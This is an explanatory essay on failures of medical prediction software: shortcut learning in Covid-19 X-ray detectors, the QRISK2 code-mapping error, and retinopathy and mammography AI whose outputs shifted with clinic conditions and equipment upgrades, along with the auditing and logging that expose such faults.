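Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some hospitals were short of laboratory tests for the virus, and the tests sometimes missed infections. Several research groups trained neural networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays instead, and reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt and audited detectors of this kind. They concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease in the lungs.

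### How the source of an image gave away its label

Developers train a detector on X-rays of people with and without Covid-19, and many took the two groups of images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues did the same in their first dataset, so that their detectors would resemble the published ones. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers.

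The two groups therefore differed in ways unrelated to the virus. Radiographers put a letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter varied between the collections. Some images from papers had arrows pointing at the disease. The patients' positions differed too. A network that could distinguish the collections would get the label right almost every time without using the lungs.

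The learning algorithm only reduces the error on the labels, so a letter in the corner of the image is as useful for training as a patch of diseased lung. Computer scientists call a feature like the letter a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease.

The researchers also built a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. It combined 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital in the Valencia region of Spain with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same regional system. The negative and positive X-rays still came from different periods, and hospitals may have changed how they took and processed X-rays in between.

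### The drop on images from elsewhere

The researchers trained a standard image network on each dataset, then tested it on held-back images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. DeGrave (2024) reports the scores in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study.

| Training images | AUROC on held-back images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
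|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first detector's lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The second detector's lead fell by about 60%, even though its training images came from a single region.

The same drop appeared in nine other network designs, including three developed specifically for Covid-19. A logistic regression did no better. It was also not readable like the one from the pneumonia project, because its inputs were 1,024 features that another network had extracted from the images, and none of them had a name that a doctor would recognise.

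Another possible explanation for the gap was that the labels meant different things. X-rays printed in medical papers tend to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. Even a detector that had learned the real signs of Covid-19 would miss them. The researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation, though it was still unclear which ones.

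### How the researchers found the shortcuts

They began with saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Their method gradually blends a Covid-negative reference image into the X-ray under study, measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way, and averages the results over many references. The reliability of such maps is disputed, and the researchers used them to form hypotheses to test.

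The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters, the arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for Covid-19. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

The researchers then looked for what distinguished the positive images from the negative ones. They trained one network to alter negative X-rays until they passed for positive, and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which made the alterations more convincing. To discourage needless changes, they also penalized the altering networks when reversing an alteration did not restore the original image.

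The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect. But the networks had also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes showed which features in the data a detector could use, though it might not have used all of them. The researchers' detectors reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the alterations must have included most of the features the detectors used.

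Finally, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand and recorded the change in each score, in log odds as in the pneumonia formulas. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised its estimated probability of Covid-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. The letter had a large effect on both scores but did not determine them alone.

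Any edit to an image might affect a network's output, so the researchers compared these changes with the effects of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the positive image, no random patch lowered the score more than the letter did. For the negative image, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that four of the 1,000 patches raised the score more than the letter did.

In the positive images, the patients' shoulders tended to appear at the top edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the estimated odds of Covid-19 rose more than 600-fold, although the probability stayed below 1%. They later repeated both kinds of edit on a random sample of X-rays and confirmed that the detectors used these shortcuts throughout the dataset.

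Earlier teams had missed the problem partly because they looked at so few images. According to DeGrave and colleagues, COVID-Net's developers published saliency maps for three X-rays and reported no sign of shortcuts. Other groups published maps for one to three X-rays. COVID-Net was one of the best-known detectors, but when DeGrave and colleagues trained its design on their own data, its performance fell on outside images, as the other detectors' had.

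These detectors probably harmed few patients. The trade magazine Clinical Lab Products reports that multiple hospitals had installed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. It quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of such detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent".

### Distribution shift without shortcuts

Distribution shift can also harm a model that has learned no shortcuts. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (2020) trained a model to predict acute kidney injury in one American health system, then tested it there and in five others. Patients were significantly older in three of the five. All five had lower overall rates of kidney injury than the first system, but three had higher rates of the moderate and severe forms. With such differences between patients, even a model that used only medically sensible inputs could estimate their risks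 wrongly.

A shortcut may go unnoticed until a change in the data breaks its connection with the disease. The held-back images came from the same collections as the training images, so the letters on them still predicted Covid-19, and the detectors scored above 0.99. In the other dataset the letters differed in other ways, and the shortcut stopped working.

Functional opacity makes such failures harder to foresee, because people cannot compare a rule they do not know with the conditions at a new hospital. The direction of the X-ray beam is an example. In the first dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 40% of the images from the American hospital and 26% of those from the online collection. In Valencia, it did so in 4.7% of the negative images and 58.1% of the positive ones. If a detector had learned from the first dataset that a front-to-back view counts against Covid-19, anyone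 who could read that rule and knew how Valencia's hospitals took their X-rays could have predicted that it would mislead there. DeGrave considers the view a possible cause of the drop in performance, but not a complete explanation.

Without the rule, an auditor has to guess which of the many differences between two hospitals will matter, and medical intuition may be a poor guide. Grote notes that image networks tend to rely more on texture, such as the lighting of a medical image, than on shape, such as the structure of a tumour, while people do the opposite. He also thinks deep learning models are especially vulnerable to distribution shift because they have so many inputs.

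### What a second hospital can miss

External validation showed that the Covid-19 detectors failed, but an AUROC of 0.76 does not show why, or whether they would do better or worse at a third hospital. To answer those questions, someone had to work out at least part of the rule the detectors used.

A good external result can also mislead. In both datasets, men made up a higher proportion of the positive patients than of the negative ones. The researchers retrained their network to recognise a patient's sex and, separately, the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUROC was at least 0.949 in every test, including those on images from the other dataset. A Covid-19 detector could have gained accuracy on both datasets by raising its estimate for men. The evidence is indirect, because it shows that the network could learn to recognise sex, not that the detectors used it. But part of the external AUROC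 of 0.76 may have come from shortcuts that happened to work in both datasets.

A patient's sex, unlike the style of a letter, may be a genuine clue to the risk of infection. But it is not a sign of Covid-19 in the lungs, and the doctor already knows the patient's sex. If the detector works partly by recognising men, a doctor who combines its output with the patient's sex counts the same evidence twice. The detector might also do badly in a hospital where women were infected more often than men.

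### Shortcuts in other medical images

Covid-19 detectors are an extreme case because their developers built the training sets in a hurry from unrelated collections, but DeGrave describes similar faults elsewhere. Some detectors of collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such a detector would do well on old X-rays but might miss the untreated patients who need it most. A skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe responded partly to the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. Researchers discovered this by photographing skin lesions before and after applying the ink and comparing the system's outputs.

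In the same thesis, DeGrave examined several dermatology systems and found that they relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists also use and partly on irrelevant ones, including artefacts of how the picture was taken. So a model can learn medically relevant features and still be unreliable when the camera or lighting changes.

Developers can check a dataset for some shortcuts before they build a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for a particular shortcut. If a network separates positive from negative images with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely available Covid-19 dataset from computer scientists, but the tests found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.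 A dataset that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

The problem persisted in 2025. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable Covid-19 models, and says it is not limited to Covid-19 or to certain network designs. The paper presents software that checks X-ray collections and flags images for people to review. It also cautions that adding more data does not necessarily help. In the Covid-19 case, for example, another 100,000 negative X-rays from the same American hospital would have left the letters just as informative.

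### Auditing a kidney-injury model

An audit is easier to start when a model's inputs have names. In 2019 DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, trained a network on the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The network predicted 55.8% of the episodes that occurred in hospital, with two false alerts for every correct one. It predicted 90.2% of the episodes severe enough to require dialysis.

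The developers tested which inputs mattered across the whole model by setting variables to zero and measuring how its predictions changed. They also trained the network to forecast related blood tests, so that a doctor could see whether a warning of kidney injury came with a forecast of worsening results. These checks can reveal gross errors. The developers would have good reason to worry if removing creatinine made no difference, or if the network predicted kidney injury along with steadily improving blood tests.

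Setting one variable at a time to zero can miss an important input when another carries the same information. Suppose the network adds 2 to a patient's score if the record contains either a prescription for a painkiller or a nurse's note that it was given. For a patient with both entries, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so each looks irrelevant, although removing both would lower it by 2. Testing every pair of inputs would reveal this overlap but not one among three entries, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

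Zero can also be a misleading replacement. In the pneumonia database, it stood for both normal and missing values, and in other records it might produce a combination of values that no real patient could have. The network's response to such a combination is weak evidence of how it handles real patients.

The blood-test forecasts have a different weakness, because they come from the same network and records as the warning. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they already worry about. If the network had learned to treat frequent testing as a sign of danger, it might predict both kidney injury and rising creatinine from the doctors' suspicions. The two predictions would agree, and both might become less accurate in a hospital that tests every patient daily.

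Neither check could guarantee that the model would work outside the veterans' hospitals. When researchers tried it on other patients, the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reported that it works, "but not without some tweaking". *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) notes that several more recent models have scored above 0.90 in development, but that systematic reviews have repeatedly found too little external validation.

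### Does a model have to be transparent to work elsewhere?

The Covid-19 experiments fit well with Grote's claim that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in new settings. To see whether better data would help, DeGrave and colleagues built a third dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same Valencia hospitals and the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset. The network trained on it was no easier to understand than the one trained on the second dataset, but its AUROC on the American and online images was 0.80, compared with 0.70. Its performance also fell much less between the internal and external tests. The saliency maps highlighted the lungs more, though they still highlighted some shortcuts.

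Another experiment supports Grote's doubt that developers could remove every misleading feature from medical data. After learning that the letters mattered, the researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which removed the text, and retrained the detectors. They did no better on outside images, probably because the images contained many overlapping shortcuts. A network that lost one could use others, such as the size of the lungs within the frame or the overall brightness. An audit of one version of a model may not apply to the next, because retraining can replace the shortcut that the auditors found.

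DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to apply explanation methods before a model enters clinical use. Their results support using such methods, but the external test first revealed the failure, and better data reduced it. Explanations were most useful between these two steps, when the researchers needed to know what had gone wrong.

Knowing where the images came from would have been enough to raise suspicion about the first dataset, without any study of the network. Such knowledge also has limits, since the researchers knew the source of every collection in the Valencia dataset and still expected fewer shortcuts than it contained.

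## The QRISK2 calculator error: a published formula, wrongly run by its software

In April 2016 TPP, a British software company, found that its record system for general practices was miscalculating some patients' risk of heart attack and stroke. The system, SystmOne, used a published formula called QRISK2. The formula worked, but SystmOne sometimes entered the wrong diagnoses into it, and some of the errors dated from 2009.

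QRISK2 is a regression model, far simpler than the networks used to look for Covid-19 in X-rays. The incident is a good test of structural opacity because anyone could read the formula, but the way SystmOne ran it was hidden.

### What QRISK2 computes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. According to *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, its developers derived it in 2008 from the records of 355 general practices and tested it on 364 practices in another database. *Maternal Cardiovascular Risk Assessment 3-to-11 Years Postpartum* lists the inputs to the 2016 version, which include age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index and several yes-or-no diagnoses, such as diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis.

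It is a Cox regression, a standard method for predicting events over time. In simplified form, without its curves and interactions, the formula is

risk = 1 − S^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Here S is the chance that a reference patient, whose inputs are all zero, goes ten years without a heart attack or stroke. The βs are weights, as in the pneumonia regression. When x represents a diagnosis, it is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

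Doctors use the result to decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Since 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidance in England, has recommended offering them to patients whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. Before then, the threshold was 20%.

### Between the record and the formula

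General practices store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used the Read 2 coding system and SystmOne used CTV3, so TPP needed a table that matched the two. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were already missing from the calculator, made by the company ClinRisk, before TPP built it into SystmOne. TPP said that errors in matching Read 2 to CTV3 made the problem worse.

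David Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search its records for patients at risk. A doctor who cleared the calculator and typed in the details by hand avoided the error, and the online version of QRISK2 was unaffected.

One wrong match can change a patient's treatment. Suppose, for example, that S is 0.96, a patient's other inputs double the exponent from 1 to 2, and rheumatoid arthritis multiplies it by 1.5. With arthritis, the exponent is 3 and the risk is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. Without arthritis, the exponent is 2 and the risk is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%.

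| Diagnosis in the record | Fault in the matching table | Correct risk | Risk on the screen | Consequence at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | The code is missing, so x = 0 | 11.5% | 7.8% | The doctor does not offer a statin |
| Gout | The code is matched to rheumatoid arthritis, so x = 1 | 7.8% | 11.5% | The doctor offers a statin unnecessarily |

Before 2014, when the threshold was 20%, neither mistake would have changed these patients' treatment. The MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that the real errors could make scores too high or too low. Missing codes for diseases that raise risk can only lower a score, so at least some of the overestimates presumably came from wrong matches.

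A zero in the formula can mean that the patient doesn't have arthritis or that the software failed to recognise the code for it. Either way, the screen shows a plausible percentage. A doctor who knew the patient well might have noticed that arthritis was missing from the calculator, but had no chance to notice in a search through a whole practice's records.

### The response

TPP reported the problem to the body then responsible for NHS data, and the MHRA heard about it on 26 April, according to Management in Practice. NHS England's accounts do not explain how TPP found the problem. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that on-screen messages had been warning doctors of possible inaccuracies for some months. But the calculator stayed in use until May, when the MHRA directed TPP to disable it. Doctors were to use the online version in the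 meantime.

The MHRA announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed. TPP told Pulse that it had worked with the regulator and the NHS data body on a new matching table, and that the calculator had passed external validation.

TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. This figure is best understood as the number of records that needed checking, because the corrected calculator used each patient's latest data. Someone with a correct score of 9% a few years earlier might have passed 10% just by getting older. Geddes wrote that tests suggested the old and new scores differed relatively little on average, and that the main danger was to patients whose score crossed a treatment threshold.

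NHS England gave first priority to people who weren't taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and second priority to those who had moved from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. For patients who were taking statins but now scored below 10%, the true untreated risk could not be recovered, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new score. Doctors could suggest that these patients stay on the drug or stop it for a trial period and repeat the score each year.

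The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients to be low. Grant Ingrams, a doctors' representative quoted by Pulse, said that one patient might have had a stroke after a falsely low score and another might have had side effects from an unnecessary statin. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient for reviews that ran until October 2017, with TPP funding the payments. Claims for 260,000 patients would have come to £1.69 million.

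### Silent errors

Creel describes a silent error as one in which a program accepts data and returns a number without doing the calculation the programmer expects. Her example is Python, whose ready-made integration functions accept many types of data but may treat some unexpectedly. A programmer can trace every line she wrote and miss the mistake, because it comes from a mismatch between her assumptions and someone else's function.

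The QRISK2 fault was similar. An MHRA spokesperson, quoted in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016), attributed it to "the interaction between QRisk2 and TPP". Someone could have checked the formula and the medical records separately and found nothing wrong with either. Creel's structural transparency includes knowing how the parts of a program work together, and she suggests using a map of the code to show this. A map of SystmOne's code would have made the matching table stand out as a place where errors could enter.

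Creel's example of the two cosmology packages shows that comparing programs can expose silent errors even when nobody has a complete map of the code. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017) reports that both packages had faults, including imprecise integration and subtle coding errors that would probably have stayed hidden without thorough testing. Creel names the packages as CLASS and CAMB, but the survey's paper names CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. Neither program could be assumed correct, so a disagreement showed only that at least one was wrong, and the researchers had to find out which.

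### Test patients and a second program

The same approach would work in a clinic. Testers could invent patients, calculate their correct scores independently and check that the software reproduces them. The invented patients need full medical records with coded diagnoses, because manual entry bypassed the fault in SystmOne's calculator. A tester who typed "rheumatoid arthritis: yes" would have seen a correct score.

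The test patients also need to cover every diagnostic code, since one disease can have many. Suppose a formula uses 12 diagnoses with 25 codes each. Twelve test patients, each with the most common code for a different diagnosis, might all get correct scores even if the software mishandled a rarer code. Testing every code would take 300 patients.

Staff can use a second implementation of the formula to check the software on real patients. QRISK2 already had one, the online calculator, so staff could have entered details from a sample of records and compared the results with SystmOne's. If the software gave one patient in 200 a wrong score, a random sample of 100 patients would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 99% chance.

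The second program must be independent where errors are likely, because two programs that share a faulty matching table will give the same wrong answer. Writing an independent version can be difficult even when the formula is public. In LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion*, researchers recalculating scores in Leicester noted that they lacked codes for high blood pressure and type 1 diabetes. One of them was unsure which coding system the software used and planned to submit codes from four systems to see what it returned.

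*Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* describes another independent version, which researchers wrote in Java. Their database lacked some of the inputs, so they assumed that no participant had rheumatoid arthritis or atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. They reasoned that each condition affected less than 1% of the population and would make little difference overall. This assumption is defensible in a study of a large group, but a patient with rheumatoid arthritis would get the same underestimate as in the invented example.

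Measures of average accuracy are also poor at detecting such faults, because an error that affects one patient in 200 would barely change the AUROC. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* notes that researchers had repeatedly validated the QRISK formulas on other groups of patients. However, validating a formula in a research database does not test SystmOne's matching table.

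One round of tests wouldn't be enough either, because QRISK2's developers updated it every year and practices can create their own forms for entering data. Cegedim Healthcare told users in *QRISK2 and Local Templates* (January 2018) of an NHS England safety notice about a local form whose codes QRISK2 did not count. The supplier's software could have passed every test before a practice introduced that form.

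### Code for machine-learning models

For many machine-learning models, outsiders have no second program to compare them with. In October 2020 the computational biologist Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues complained in *Nature* about a Google Health study of AI for detecting breast cancer. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recounts their objection that the study disclosed too little about its code and how Google had tested it. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) cites the same critique as an example of how missing code and details can make influential work impossible to reproduce. Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, who had carried out the study, published a reply.

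Other developers have since tried to meet this criticism without releasing their models. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung-cancer screening, cites Haibe-Kains and colleagues but withholds its model's code because of patents and the code's dependence on internal tools. It releases the model's predictions and the code that evaluates them, and describes the methods so that others can rebuild the system. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the reported accuracy, but they cannot check how the software turns a scan into a prediction, which is where an error like SystmOne's would occur.

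A written description is also less useful for a neural network than for a regression. Correct programs that use QRISK2's published weights will all give the same score for the same inputs, but two teams that train their own networks from the same description will usually end up with different parameters. If their networks disagree about a patient, that need not mean either team made a mistake. For a proper comparison, the second team needs to load the first team's trained parameters into its own program. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) withholds both the parameters and the code for its modified networks to protect the system's commercial prospects. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) offers the model and parts of its code to academic researchers, case by case.

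Most published prediction models come without code. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, used a language model to examine 3,967 papers that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, two guidelines for reporting prediction models. Only 12.2% of the papers shared code, though the rate reached 15.8% in 2025. The rate across the field may be lower, because researchers who cite a reporting guideline probably care more than most about transparency.

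Published code was often hard to reuse. Of the 380 collections of code that Sounack and colleagues could examine, 37.6% listed the other software the program needed, and 21.6% gave the versions. Of the 286 that used random numbers, 64.3% fixed their starting point, which helps others get the same result. Only 3.9% of the 380 contained tests, or about 15 collections from nearly 4,000 papers. The language model's judgements were imperfect, but those on whether tests were present matched human reviewers' in all 35 collections checked.

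The QRISK2 formula's code was already online, so publishing research code would not have prevented the error. TPP had to write or adapt other software to connect the formula to its records. A hospital that installs a published neural network also needs software to fetch the images, convert them and attach each result to the right patient. The researchers' code may not include any of this software, so the hospital has to test the installed system as well.

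### Is structural opacity a problem for the clinic?

Grote considers functional and run opacity particularly relevant to his argument about clinical medicine, and leaves structural opacity aside. In the QRISK2 case, a statistician could know the whole rule. An accurate explanation of one patient's score would have listed age, blood pressure, cholesterol and no arthritis, but it would have helped only if the doctor had compared it with the patient's history. A log of the run might have revealed one patient's missing diagnosis, but only someone who knew the matching table could see that every patient with the same code was affected.

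Grote's emphasis still makes sense for a doctor in a consultation, who has no time to read code and can reasonably expect someone else to have tested it. It suits the supplier, the regulator or a practice choosing software less well. Structural opacity is also a problem by Grote's own pragmatist test, because the hidden fault undermined some clinicians' decisions for up to seven years, even though the formula was public.

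One incident can't show how common such faults are, and this one probably did less harm per patient than sending people with asthma and pneumonia home would have. But the scores were unusually easy to check, because any doctor who doubted one could enter the patient's details on a public website and get a second answer within minutes. If a hospital doubts the output of a neural network that the supplier hasn't released, it has to ask the supplier.

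## Eye and breast screening: when the equipment changes the answer

Google developed a neural network to examine photographs of the back of the eye and detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In the laboratory it identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy. When nurses in Thai clinics tried it, it rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, which they often had to take in poor light.

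An investigator who read the network's formula and code would not have learned how well a clinic was lit. This is run opacity in the execution sense. A later test of breast-screening software in Scotland shows that the same kind of opacity can hide a much less obvious fault.

### Poor light in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that before the network arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. Answers typically came back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge how severe it was. The network could in principle give a result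 in under ten minutes.

Google's researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use its eye-screening system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. If the system rejected an image, they had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or those who could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them.

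The internet connection caused further delays because the system processed images on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records, and patients travelled only if they needed to. She adds that clinicians themselves differ over which images are good enough to use, depending on their equipment and experience.

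Image quality can depend on the photographer as well as the room. MDedge, a medical news site, describes another study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The patients may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

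To reduce the number of rejected photographs, a clinic has to know what spoiled them, because a dark room, a badly focused camera and a cataract each need a different remedy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed referral in a trial within Thailand's national screening programme. That total combines patients with signs of eye disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose images nobody could grade, so the count alone does not separate spoiled photographs from disease.

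The project continued despite these early problems, and Google now says the network has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. When the system rejected an image, the nurses in the first clinics knew at once that something had gone wrong, an advantage that many users of medical software lack.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Mia, a commercial AI system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, reads mammograms (breast X-rays). It takes the four standard images from a screening visit and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, Mia recommends recalling the woman for further tests.

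Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia on 55,916 visits made to a regional screening programme between April 2016 and March 2019. They used stored images, so the results did not affect anyone's care. The programme had five X-ray machines of the same make and model, and the researchers knew of no differences between them when they started.

At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the programme had recalled. Yet Mia's AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.95. Suppose four women score 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 and the threshold is 0.3, so Mia recalls one of them. If a different X-ray machine adds 0.1 to every score, the order stays the same but Mia recalls two.

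The researchers gave Kheiron some of the programme's own data, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. This revealed a second problem. On four of the machines, the share of women Mia would have recalled jumped suddenly, on a different date for each machine.

The explanation was in the image headers, the data stored with each medical image that describe how a machine produced it. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, was not upgraded during the study. Mia's own software stayed the same throughout.

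| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would have recalled, monthly range | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Women the first human reader recalled, monthly range | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. A change in which women came for screening, or in how often they had cancer, is unlikely to have shown up at each machine in the same month as its new software. If the researchers had looked only at the programme's overall recall rate, they might have seen a gradual rise and blamed something else.

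The upgrade included several changes that could have affected the images, but the researchers did not establish which of them affected Mia's results. Kheiron could still correct for the effect by calculating separate thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those from after it. On the visits kept for testing, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, but it would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 298 at the original threshold. The first human reader caught 261 while recalling 5.4% of the women.

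A recall rate of 13.0% is still above the British limit of 9% for screening by two readers, although Kheiron recommends using Mia with human readers. The researchers suggested that hospitals might be allowed to adjust the threshold themselves, but thought many would lack the data or expertise to do it well.

Other evidence on the approach taken by Mia's maker, Kheiron, is more favourable. Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded that AI could act as an independent reader across different screening programmes and types of mammography equipment. Ng, the corresponding author, had a Kheiron address. The Scottish results do not rule this out, since Mia did well once it had suitable thresholds. But they show that a hospital cannot assume that a threshold chosen elsewhere, or even for the same machine a year earlier, will work.

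### A similar shift in London

Google's mammography system had a similar problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested it on stored images from five British screening services. It would have recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer one, the type used in Scotland. Each machine was used on a different group of women, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the equipment than the dates of the Scottish upgrades.

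The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites without showing its results to the staff who read the mammograms. They had chosen the threshold using images from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After roughly two weeks, they found that the system was flagging too many women for recall and raised the threshold.

| London service | AI system, first threshold | First human reader, same weeks | AI system, new threshold | First human reader, same weeks |
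|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the system's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met this target, but service 2 remained more than five points above the first reader. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to causes including newer machines, changes in how human readers worked and differences between the groups of women. They expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate shifts, but think larger changes in the images may require retraining the model.

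The team relied on the recall rate because a hospital learns it immediately. It can take years to discover which cancers a system missed; in their test on stored images, the researchers followed women for 39 months. An upgrade that lowers the scores is therefore more dangerous than one that raises them, because too many recalls soon fill the clinics, while too few could be mistaken for an improvement.

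### Faults outside the algorithm and the code

Creel's examples of the balloon-borne telescopes and the arrest records help explain why reading Mia closely would not have been enough. A computer that stores the number 5 in eight bits holds 00000101, and if a cosmic ray flips the first bit, the number becomes 133. Engineers therefore build these telescopes with circuits that are less prone to such flips and can detect and repair them.

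Biased arrest records can distort a defendant's reoffending score even when every machine is working properly and a log of the defendant's three previous arrests is accurate. To recognise the problem, someone has to know how the police produced those records.

Like the cosmic ray, the mammography upgrade altered the data before the model used them, and a person reading the model could not have known when it happened. But the X-ray machines were working as intended, and each file accurately recorded its machine's output. As with the arrest records, the useful information was how the data had been produced. Someone who knew Mia's rule completely could perhaps have predicted the effect of version 1.8, but would still have needed the header to know which images came from that version.

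### What a record of the run must hold

Suppose an AI system recommends recalling a woman whose mammogram two radiologists consider normal. Further tests find no cancer, and she asks the hospital what went wrong. The hospital recorded only "AI: recall", so it can't answer her, because many faults could have led to the same recommendation. A useful record of the run would include at least the items below.

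| Item in the record | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier installed a new model, which scores the same images differently |
| Raw input, as the system received it | The images belonged to another patient, or the file was damaged |
| Version of the preprocessing software, which resizes and adjusts images for the model | An update made the images brighter or cut off an edge |
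| X-ray machine, its software version and its settings | An upgrade or an unusual exposure changed the images |
| Missing values | One of the four views was absent, and the program substituted a blank image |
| Threshold | The hospital used a threshold meant for other equipment |
| Output, both the score and the recommendation | The score was below the threshold, but another program recorded a recall |

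An investigator can begin by rerunning the saved images with the same software versions. If the recorded score is 0.35 and the second run also gives 0.35, a temporary hardware error and an unrecorded change of model are both unlikely. The investigator then checks that the images belong to the right woman and that all four views are present.

The next step is to check whether the threshold matches the X-ray machine's software. The header shows version 1.8, but the record shows a threshold of 0.27, which the hospital chose for version 1.7. With the right threshold for version 1.8, say 0.43, the system would not have recommended a recall. The hospital can now correct the setting and look for other women it affected. If it had saved the score of 0.35 without the software version, it could not have judged whether the score justified a recall, because 0.35 is above the threshold for version 1.7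 but below the one for version 1.8.

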